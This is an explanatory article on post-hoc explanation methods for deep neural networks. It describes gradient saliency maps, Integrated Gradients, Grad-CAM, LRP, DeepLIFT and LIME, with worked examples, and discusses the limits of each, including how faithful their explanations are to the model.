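# Post-hoc explanation of deep learning models: how the methods work and where they fall short

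## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what is it meant to do?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour, produced after training by a separate procedure that leaves the model unchanged. The model is usually a deep neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training, not from rules written by a programmer. One common kind is a heat map over a photograph, brightest on the pixels that mattered most to the label the network gave. Another is a list of scores showing how far each entry on a loan application pushed the result up or down.

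These methods belong to the field of explainable AI, or XAI. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2022) trace the term back half a century to work on expert systems and call current work a second wave. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) that early AI systems were fairly easy to interpret. Demand for explanations grew as opaque networks replaced them and began to inform decisions in areas such as medicine and law.

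### What a trained network is

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, on 1.2 million labelled images. The input is the photograph as a long list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Each of the network's seven layers multiplies the numbers from the layer before by weights and adds them up in many different combinations. The first five layers are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each patch matches. The last two are fully connected, which means each output depends on every number from the layer before.

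Units called ReLUs sit between layers and compute max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, so extra layers would not let the network compute anything new.

The final layer produces 1,000 numbers, which are still called class scores. The category with the highest score is the network's answer, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. In tests that are now old, the top answer was wrong for 39.7% of images outside the training set, and the right category was missing from the top five for 17.7%.

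Training sets the weights through repeated small corrections, each computed from a gradient. A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each number that could change, and each derivative measures how fast a quantity changes as that number changes slightly. Training uses the derivatives of the error with respect to the weights. Many explanation methods instead hold the weights fixed and compute the derivatives of a class score with respect to the pixels. Both use the same algorithm, back-propagation, which works backwards from the output layer.

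A linear classifier can be explained without a special method. Its score for a class is S(I) = w · I + b, where I is the list of pixel values, w a list of weights and b a constant. Raising one pixel by one unit changes the score by that pixel's weight, on every image. In a deep network, a pixel's effect depends on all the other pixels, because they determine which ReLUs are active. Simonyan and colleagues therefore use the linear formula only as an approximation near one image, replacing w with the gradient of the class score at that image.

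The network is opaque because its weights and calculations do not amount to a reason that a person could follow, even though anyone who has the network can print out every weight and repeat every multiplication.

### Explaining afterwards or building to be read

The alternative to explaining an opaque model is to build one that is interpretable by design, so that its own computation is the explanation. The usual example is a small decision tree. Liao and Varshney observe that the whole tree shows the model's general logic, the path a case takes explains its result, and the other branches show what would have led to a different result. A deep network requires a separate technique for each of these three kinds of explanation.

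The boundary between models that are interpretable by themselves and models that need a post-hoc explanation is not sharp. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that a person cannot think through a rule system as a whole if it has too many rules, and that even a linear regression may need charts before a lay audience can follow it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questions the common assertion that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs checking. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that weights some words more heavily than others. Researchers took those weights as a built-in explanation until later tests cast doubt on that interpretation.

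Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper calling for firmer foundations in the field, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible but note that many modern models, large language models included, have no known version of that kind. Others are trying to build one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces the weakness of post-hoc methods to ordinary training, which optimises prediction and does nothing to tie the output to variables that a person could read. On that view a post-hoc method can succeed, but nothing guarantees that it will. (Whether high-stakes decisions should do without opaque models altogether is a further dispute.)

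Explanation methods also differ in scope and in the access to the model they require. A local explanation concerns one output, such as the label on one photograph, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves overall. A model-agnostic method only needs to run the model on inputs and observe the outputs, so it works on any model. A model-specific method uses the model's internals. For example, back-propagating a gradient requires the weights and a differentiable network.

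The main families of method are these:

- Gradient methods compute how a score would respond to a tiny change in each input number. On images they yield a saliency map, which is a heat map of per-pixel scores.
- Perturbation methods alter or remove parts of the input and record what happens to the output. Some then fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one, either near one input or everywhere. LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known methods, belong here.
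- Counterfactual methods search for a small change to the input that would have produced a different output, such as a higher income on a refused loan application.
- Example-based methods point to training data, either cases that resemble the one in question or cases that shaped the model's answer to it.
- Concept-based methods look inside the network for patterns that correspond to ideas people have names for, such as stripes or wheels.

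Gradient and perturbation methods mostly produce feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its part in one output. Researchers do not all agree on whether mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's internal algorithms piece by piece, is post-hoc. Moshkovitz and colleagues count it as post-hoc, but *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a separate branch of research.

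Researchers and users favour different families of explanation methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Concept-based methods appeared in 31% of the papers and feature attribution in 18%. In the same team's small survey of 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods, 70.6% reported using feature attribution, spread over 16 different techniques. The most common reason for choosing a method was ease of implementation or good documentation (52.9%), while 29.4% cited rigorous research backing.

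### What people want explanations for

The same 34 people also gave their goals, and each could name more than one. Understanding patterns in data and increasing trust were each named by 58.8%, debugging by 52.9%, and compliance with regulations by only 8.8%. The survey did not target people affected by a model's decisions, who would presumably have answered differently. Lipton had already found that the motives for interpretability were diverse and occasionally in conflict, and the conflicts become clear when each goal is restated as a question.

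A developer who is debugging a model wants to know what it relies on. Suppose an image classifier gives a high score for "boat" to any photograph with enough water in it. It may do well on test images but fail on a boat in a car park. The developer needs to know how the model computes its scores across many cases, and an explanation that misreports this could lead them to fix the wrong thing.

A doctor looking at a single prediction has to decide whether to act on it. An explanation can help with that decision even if it doesn't describe the model correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its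 answer.

Someone refused a loan may want to know what would have to change, or whether the refusal was lawful. European law recognises this kind of interest. The General Data Protection Regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and Article 86 of the EU's AI Act establishes a right to an explanation. An accurate explanation may still be useless for the purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a counterfactual that matches the model exactly, but in which the recommended change is to the person's age.

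Günther and colleagues ask how much such a person learns from a correct explanation. They start with the set of all functions that the model might be, given what the person already knows. Seeing the decision on one case rules out every function that would have decided that case differently, and seeing the explanation then rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation informative only if it leaves a less complex set than the decision alone did, where complexity measures how well the functions in a set can fit random noise. A gradient is not informative when the model could be any differentiable function, because two smooth functions can share a value and a slope at one point and differ greatly everywhere else. SHAP is also uninformative when the model could be any decision tree.

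Whether an explanation is informative depends on which functions the model could be. Gradients become informative if there are limits on how steep and how curved the function can be, and SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees. Trained networks may well be simpler or more stable than arbitrary smooth functions, but the explanation does not establish that, so the applicant would need assurance of it from another source.

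Scientists often want to use post-hoc explanations to learn about the world beyond the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a chain in which a model approximates a natural phenomenon and an explanation approximates the model. Scientists can check the model's predictions against real outcomes and the explanation against the model, but neither check examines the mechanism behind the phenomenon. For example, a network might predict a disease perfectly from a symptom. A perfect explanation would then report the symptom, but that would not be evidence that the symptom causes the disease. Oh and Jin conclude that the chain can support candidate hypotheses if outside evidence backs them up, and that improving the model or the explanation does not change this.

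Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, are somewhat more hopeful, though they also want explanations to be embedded in a research process and open to testing. In one of their cases, particle physicists added certain physical quantities to a network's training data and found that performance hardly improved. When they statistically removed the information about such quantities from the data, performance collapsed. The network had evidently extracted the information by itself. The experiments showed what the network had learned but not how it had extracted it, which Boge and Mosig consider a separate question.

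Liao and Varshney base the design of explanations on the variety of questions users ask. A team including Liao had compiled more than 50 such questions about AI systems, in nine categories, from interviews with 20 designers. Liao and Varshney match categories to methods, suggesting LIME or SHAP for "why this prediction?" and counterfactual methods for "how could the result be different?". Some questions are about training data or overall accuracy, which an explanation of a single output does not address.

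### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most of these uses require an explanation to be true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Much of the earlier literature had conflated the two. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations may give fluent, plausible reasons for a classifier's output that have no connection to the classifier's calculations.

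They worry most about explanations that are highly plausible but have low faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation looked absurd, the judge would at least be wary of it.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test its faithfulness, because people who need the explanation do not already know how the model works. A faithful explanation also does not guarantee understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 participants explanations whose correctness was known by construction. Even when the explanations were fully correct, only some participants could predict the model's outputs well above chance.

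### The missing answer key

An image classifier's predictions are easy to check because people have labelled the test images. Nobody has a comparable list of the pixels that mattered to a network's output, so when two explanation methods disagree, we can't look up the correct answer.

Post-hoc explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict diabetes and applied four feature-attribution methods to one positive prediction. Each method gave a different explanation. SHAP scored the patient's body-mass index as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients scored it as evidence in favour.

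Even when a model is simple enough for anybody to read, full knowledge of it does not settle which feature is more important, because that depends on what "important" means. Take a linear model whose output is 0.7 times one feature plus 0.3 times another. Rawal and colleagues report that a common practice is to treat the pair (0.7, 0.3) as the correct explanation for every case, and they object that a local explanation should depend on the case. For a person one unit above average on the first feature and ten units above on the second, the first adds 0.7 to the output and the second adds 3. The first feature has the larger weight, but the second accounts for most of this person's result.

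*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) found that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", and nine years later Moshkovitz and colleagues still see no consensus on what counts as one. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests of faithfulness. These tests make different assumptions and can give different results for the same method, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than asking whether it is faithful. Their reason is that an explanation simpler than the model must lose something, so a determined critic will always find a case where it fails.

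For a time, researchers usually judged explanations by eye. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts that the paper introducing SmoothGrad, a method for producing cleaner saliency maps, justified this by the lack of ground truth. Evaluation is even less rigorous outside research. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents reported difficulty knowing how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. About three-quarters nevertheless said that the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly.

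## How do gradient-based methods turn a network into a heat map?

The first saliency maps for large image classifiers were noisy, and most later gradient methods began as attempts to fix them. Some made the maps look cleaner, while others addressed a mathematical flaw that gives a score of zero to some pixels that clearly mattered.

### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues take the map directly from w, the gradient of the class score S at the image. It has one entry for each colour channel c of each pixel (i, j). To get a single number per pixel, they ignore the signs and keep the largest entry:

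M(i, j) = max over c of |w(i, j, c)|

A pixel is bright on this map if a small change in its colour would change the score a lot. Producing the whole map takes one forward run and one backward run of the network, however many pixels there are. An alternative is to cover one part of the image at a time with a grey square and record how far the score drops. Bau (2024) points out in *Salience Maps* that this takes hundreds of runs for a single image.

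The bright areas of the maps tend to fall on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition, although they had trained their network only on category labels, without object positions. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on positions. Because the raw map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they used a colour-segmentation algorithm to extend the bright areas to the rest of it.

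Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) object in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that a map that ignores the gradients' signs cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) nevertheless found in *SmoothGrad* that unsigned maps of photographs were clearer. They suggest this is because the sign depends on the scene. For example, brightening the pixels of a dark ball on a light background lowers the score for "ball", while brightening a white ball on a dark background raises it. They also found that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest. Unless the software caps these values, the map may come out almost entirely black, so what a viewer sees depends partly on display settings.

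### Cleaner maps

Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel:

xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Ancona and colleagues trace the practice of multiplying the gradient by the input to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on DeepLIFT, and report that it was originally meant to sharpen the map. Some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues note that an edge between black and white in the image produces an edge in the product even if the gradient map has none.

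A better argument for multiplying the gradient by the input is that the product measures each input's contribution to the output rather than the output's sensitivity to that input. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, for someone who has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), which the investor needs when deciding where to put the next dollar. The products are $105,000 and $10,000, which are the amounts each investment contributes to the predicted $115,000.

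Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, developed it from an earlier method called DeconvNet because they wanted something that worked on a broader range of networks. The change concerns the ReLUs. Let z be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass, and R the signal that reaches it from the layer above on the way back. Ordinary back-propagation passes R on only if z > 0, since a ReLU is flat for negative inputs. DeconvNet ignores z and passes R on only if R > 0. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions:

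R below = R above if z > 0 and R above > 0, otherwise 0

Guided backpropagation removes negative signals at every ReLU and leaves crisp outlines, but the result is no longer the gradient of the score. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the method can miss inputs that lower the score. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that guided backpropagation's maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical on a photograph of both animals. The method also fails the randomization tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which the plain gradient passes.

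SmoothGrad leaves the backward pass alone and averages many maps. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the noise came from derivatives that fluctuate over tiny distances. To check, they shifted an image so slightly that a person could not see the difference and the classifier still gave the right answer. The derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably along the way. Their remedy is to add random noise to n copies of the image, compute a gradient map M for each, and take the mean:

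SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and increasing the number of copies beyond 50 made little visible difference. On 200 randomly chosen images, the averaged maps looked more coherent to the team than plain gradients did, though they admit that the scattered pixels might correctly show what the network relies on, in which case averaging hides real information.

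### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Smoothing does not help when the gradient is zero in the first place. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output equals x as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Moving from a baseline of 0, the reference input that represents the feature's absence, to an input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and x is the only possible cause. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0 and gradient × input is 2 × 0 = 0. SmoothGrad also gives roughly 0 unless the noise is large enough to push some noisy copies of the input below 1. The function is saturated at x = 2, meaning that the feature has already had its effect and slightly more or less of it makes no difference.

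Covering up parts of the input can fail in the same way. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network that computes min(i₁ + i₂, 1). When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so each looks irrelevant when tested alone.

Integrated Gradients looks at the whole route from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues draw a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, average the gradient along it, and multiply by the distance each feature has moved:

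IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a black baseline, this means fading the photograph in from black and averaging the gradients along the way. In the one-ReLU example, the point on the line is 2α. The slope is 1 while α is below ½ and 0 after that, so it averages ½. Multiplying that average by the input, 2, gives an attribution of 1. In the example with two inputs, each receives ½.

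These attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), the output minus the baseline output, a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so the formula reduces to (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)wᵢ, the difference from the baseline times the weight. With the average person as the baseline, this gives the 0.7 and 3 from the earlier two-feature example.

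Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total attribution within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If the total is too far off, the user needs more points.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the features, so Sundararajan and colleagues set further requirements. One is sensitivity, which requires a nonzero score for a feature if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the outputs differ. The plain gradient violates this requirement in the saturation example. Another is implementation invariance, which requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output on every input. Different weights can produce the same function, and the researchers see no reason for the explanation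 to depend on which weights training happened to produce. This requirement limits how faithful a map can be, because two networks that reach the same outputs by different calculations must receive the same map, which therefore cannot show how either network calculated its output.

These requirements still allow more than one answer, because any path from baseline to input that never doubles back gives attributions that meet them. Among single paths, only the straight line is sure to treat interchangeable features alike, which is why Sundararajan and colleagues prefer it. Averaging over several paths is also possible and can give different attributions. Take min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller of the two along the whole line. If x₁ and x₂ instead jump to their final values one at a time, averaging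 over both orders gives each ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these results is "somewhat subjective".

The method has still been useful in practice. When the team applied it to a network that predicts how molecules behave, several atoms in one molecule received identical scores although they had different neighbours. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which made the network treat atoms alike if they had the same type and the same number of each kind of bond.

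### The choice of baseline

Each attribution contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel that equals the baseline always gets an attribution of zero. Suppose a pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the score for some class is S = 1 − x, so a darker pixel means a higher score. If the pixel is black, a black baseline gives an attribution of (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0, while a white baseline gives (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1. Completeness holds in both cases, because the attribution equals the input's score minus the baseline's score, which is 1 − 1 = 0 for the black baseline and 1 − 0 = 1 for the white one.

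Smilkov and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, multiplying the gradient by the input produces a map that can never highlight the ball. Integrated Gradients has the same problem with a black baseline, and attributes the prediction entirely to the background. With a white baseline, the same network and photograph would give a map where the background is blank and the ball could be highlighted.

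Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. They include the second condition because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero. The altered picture would meet the first condition, but traces of the microscope could show up in the attributions. A black image and an image of random noise each meet both conditions. They mention that black may give cleaner edges, which is an argument about appearance.

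Other kinds of data need other baselines. For a network that takes DNA sequences as input, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results using the background frequencies of the four letters, and also by averaging over several shuffled copies of the sequence. They advise first deciding what to measure differences against. Expected gradients, a method mentioned in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), extends Integrated Gradients from a single baseline to a distribution of baselines, so the map no longer depends on one reference image, though someone still has to choose the distribution.

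Gradient × input has the same problem, because it implicitly uses a baseline of zero. The image that zero represents depends on how the data was prepared. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average image from their training images, so zero represents the average image for their network, not a black one.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to produce maps that distinguish between objects in the same image, such as a cat and a dog. The method stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of feature maps. Each feature map is a small grid showing how strongly one filter responds at each position. Filters this deep in the network tend to respond to parts of objects, and the grid still shows where those parts are. The fully connected layers that follow do not keep this spatial information.

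The first step gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight, equal to the average gradient of the class score y over its Z positions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The second step adds up the feature maps with these weights and discards negative values:

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Selvaraju and colleagues discarded the negative values because they probably mark regions that belong to other categories, and without this step the map sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object. For the networks they used, the map was a grid of only 14 × 14 cells, which they stretched to the size of the photograph. An older method, CAM, gave similar maps but required a special architecture, so users had to alter and retrain most networks first.

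A 14 × 14 grid can show that the network responded to the cat but is too coarse to show that it responded to the stripes. To recover detail, the team multiplied the map by the output of guided backpropagation and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. It has the same weakness as guided backpropagation, and Adebayo and colleagues found that it fails their tests, while Grad-CAM alone passes.

In a test of locating objects, Grad-CAM's error with a single guess was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for plain gradients on the same network. This is evidence that Grad-CAM finds objects, which may differ from what the network used. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a butterfly photograph in which the leaf also received credit, perhaps correctly, since the setting can help a classifier. Bau adds that averaging the gradients works in practice but has no theoretical justification like the one behind Integrated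 Gradients. The blur doesn't trouble him. He thinks the fine speckle of a pixel map suggests a kind of overconfidence, because a dark pixel between two bright ones is probably part of the same shape.

### Sharing out the score layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, dates from 2015. It starts with the class score and hands it down through the network, splitting it at each unit among the units that fed it. Write zⱼᵢ for the weight from unit i to unit j times the output of unit i, and zⱼ for everything unit j receives, including its bias. In the version that Ancona and colleagues analyse, the relevance r of unit i is

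rᵢ = Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] × rⱼ

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a unit with relevance 4 received 3 from one unit and −1 from another, a total of 2. The first gets 3/2 of the relevance, which is 6, and the second gets −1/2 of it, which is −2. The shares still add up to 4.

Sundararajan and colleagues list LRP among the methods that deal with saturation, but whether this version does depends on the network. Ancona and colleagues prove that if all the nonlinear units are ReLUs, it gives the same result as gradient × input. In the saturation example, the ReLU outputs 0 at x = 2, so no relevance passes through it and x gets none. With units whose output is not zero at zero input, such as sigmoids, the method also failed, because it uses the ratio of a unit's output to its input, which can become enormous when the input is small.

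DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, shares out a difference instead of the score. It runs the network on the input and on a reference input, which is another name for a baseline, and records how far each unit's value changed. At a nonlinear unit, the basic rule replaces the derivative with a ratio of these changes:

multiplier = Δoutput / Δinput

DeepLIFT multiplies these ratios back through the layers, as back-propagation does with derivatives, to get a multiplier for each input feature. The feature's attribution is that multiplier times the feature's difference from the reference. In the saturation example, 1 − x falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2, while the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so the ReLU's multiplier is ½. The two minus signs in the formula each contribute a factor of −1 and cancel, so the overall multiplier is also ½. Since x changes by 2, its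 attribution is ½ × 2 = 1. This matches the Integrated Gradients result without evaluating the points in between.

DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in scores. For example, a ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs zero until its input x passes 10. At that point, gradient × input's score for x jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10, with −10 assigned to the bias, although the output has barely changed. DeepLIFT's score rises smoothly from zero with the output.

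Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was usually a good approximation of Integrated Gradients and much faster. The exception was networks that multiply two signals together, where it lost completeness. DeepLIFT also breaks implementation invariance, as does LRP, because ratios of finite changes do not obey the chain rule that makes derivatives independent of the intermediate steps. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks with identical outputs for every input and got different attributions from both methods. (Deep SHAP, a variant of SHAP, extends DeepLIFT.)

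No rule for assigning one number to each feature can fully capture how features interact. Ancona and colleagues consider the requirement that, for every group of features, the attributions sum to the change in output when the whole group is removed. They show that gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT all meet this requirement on linear models, where they give the same attributions, but that none of them meets it on nonlinear models. For example, take the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1, so each attribution should be 1. But setting both to zero also lowers the output by only 1, so the two attributions should sum to 1.

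### What the maps cost

The methods differ in how many runs of the network they need and in what they leave to the user.

| Method | Runs of the network for one map | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | Whether to keep signs |
| Gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Nothing, but zero acts as the baseline |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 forward, 1 backward with altered ReLUs | Nothing |
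| SmoothGrad | Up to about 50 forward and backward | Noise level, number of copies |
| Integrated Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward | Baseline, number of points |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | Layer |
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Rule for splitting relevance |
| DeepLIFT | 2 forward (input and reference), 1 backward | Reference, rule for nonlinear units |

### Vision transformers

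All these methods date from 2013 to 2017, when image classifiers were convolutional. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and update the lists layer by layer. The attention mechanism makes each patch's new list a weighted mix of information from all the patches, with weights that the network also computes from the image.

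Plain gradients, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients work without adaptation on any network that is differentiable from the pixels to the score. Guided backpropagation is a rule for ReLUs, so it has no direct equivalent in transformers that use a smooth activation function instead.

To apply Grad-CAM to a transformer, one can build substitute feature maps from a late layer, where each patch of the image has its own list of numbers. One arranges the lists according to the patches' positions in the image, and the numbers at the same place in every list form one feature map. A 224 × 224 pixel image with 16 × 16 pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid, as coarse as the original Grad-CAM's. The positions are harder to interpret, though, because attention can move information between distant patches. A bright cell may therefore show where the network stored some information rather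 than where in the photograph it came from.

LRP and DeepLIFT need new rules for transformers because attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the image. In the analysis by Ancona and colleagues, DeepLIFT lost completeness on this kind of operation. They mention that LRP had given interesting results on recurrent networks, which also multiply signals, after researchers adjusted its rule for products. A transformer needs a similar rule to divide relevance between the attention weights and the values, and the heat map depends partly on that rule.

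## How do LIME and SHAP divide a prediction among its inputs?

Basic perturbation methods need no gradients, so they also work on decision trees and on models that outsiders can query but not inspect.

### Occlusion

The simplest perturbation method is occlusion, which covers one part of an image at a time with a grey square. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to test whether an image classifier was recognising objects or relying on their surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball, hiding the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the top answer. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in a late layer responded to the lettering, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

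Removing one part at a time gives misleading totals when parts work together. Consider a model with two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂

The function 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂ outputs 6 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 6, and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by 4. These drops sum to 10, more than the total change of 6, because removing either input removes the joint term 4x₁x₂, so occlusion counts that term twice. Gradient × input gives the same two scores, because the derivatives at (1, 1) are 2 + 4x₂ = 6 and 4x₁ = 4. The scores can also sum to too little, as in the min(i₁ + i₂, 1) network, where removing either input alone has no effect when both are 1.

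LIME and SHAP remove features in many combinations and then fit or average the results. This lets them split a joint term among its features, though the two methods split it differently.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A simple surrogate model may imitate a complex model well near one input, even if no simple model can imitate it everywhere.

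LIME starts by dividing the input into parts that a person can recognise. For text these are words. For images they are superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. A mask is a list of 1s and 0s recording which parts are present, so the mask of the original input is all 1s. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Draw random masks, often thousands of them, and build the altered input for each, for example by greying out the missing superpixels.
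2. Run the model on every altered input.
3. Give each result a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original: π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²). The number σ is a setting called the kernel width.
4. Fit a linear surrogate g, choosing the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where z is an altered input and z′ its mask.

The coefficients of the surrogate g are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues limit how many can be nonzero, because hundreds of weights would be too many for a person to understand. They pick K parts with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit g on only those parts.

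"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of posts outside its training set. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The test posts had the same pattern, so the test score did not reveal the problem.

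Ribeiro and colleagues also name two limits. First, some behaviour cannot be described in terms of the chosen parts. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, no set of superpixels can express the reason. Second, if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will be faithful there. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled results and showing that figure to the user.

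For tables of numbers, "present" and "absent" have no obvious meaning, so LIME uses bins. By default, the software cuts each column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, and a mask entry is 1 if the altered value falls in the same bin as the original. A coefficient therefore measures the effect of being in that bin. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes this procedure and proves that, for a linear model, the coefficients are still proportional to the gradient on average. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that LIME also ignores columns that a linear model does not use. For models that divide the input space into regions, as decision trees do, it reports artefacts that can mislead.

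### Why LIME's results vary

The kernel width decides what counts as near, and the two-input model shows how much depends on it. Let D² be the number of inputs that a mask removes. The original then has weight 1, the two masks that remove one input have weight exp(−1/σ²), and the empty mask has weight exp(−2/σ²). Fitting a line with a constant term to all four results, without a limit on the number of coefficients, gives the following:

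| Kernel width σ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Constant | Surrogate's output at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | −4.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.75 | 5.4 | 3.4 | −2.9 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 2.1 | −1.1 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 |

A narrow kernel gives the empty mask almost no weight, so the scores match those from occlusion. For the same model and input, a wide kernel gives all four masks equal weight and halves the score of x₂.

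The same thing happens with real data. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) used LIME to explain the predictions of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on a wine dataset. LIME's default width for tables was 0.75, with no reason given. At a width of 0.1 every coefficient was zero, and raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. Garreau and von Luxburg explain that when the kernel is too narrow, only samples in the same bins as the original carry any weight, so the surrogate has no differences to learn from and fits a constant. They also show that a poor setting can make an important feature vanish from the explanation even if the model is linear.

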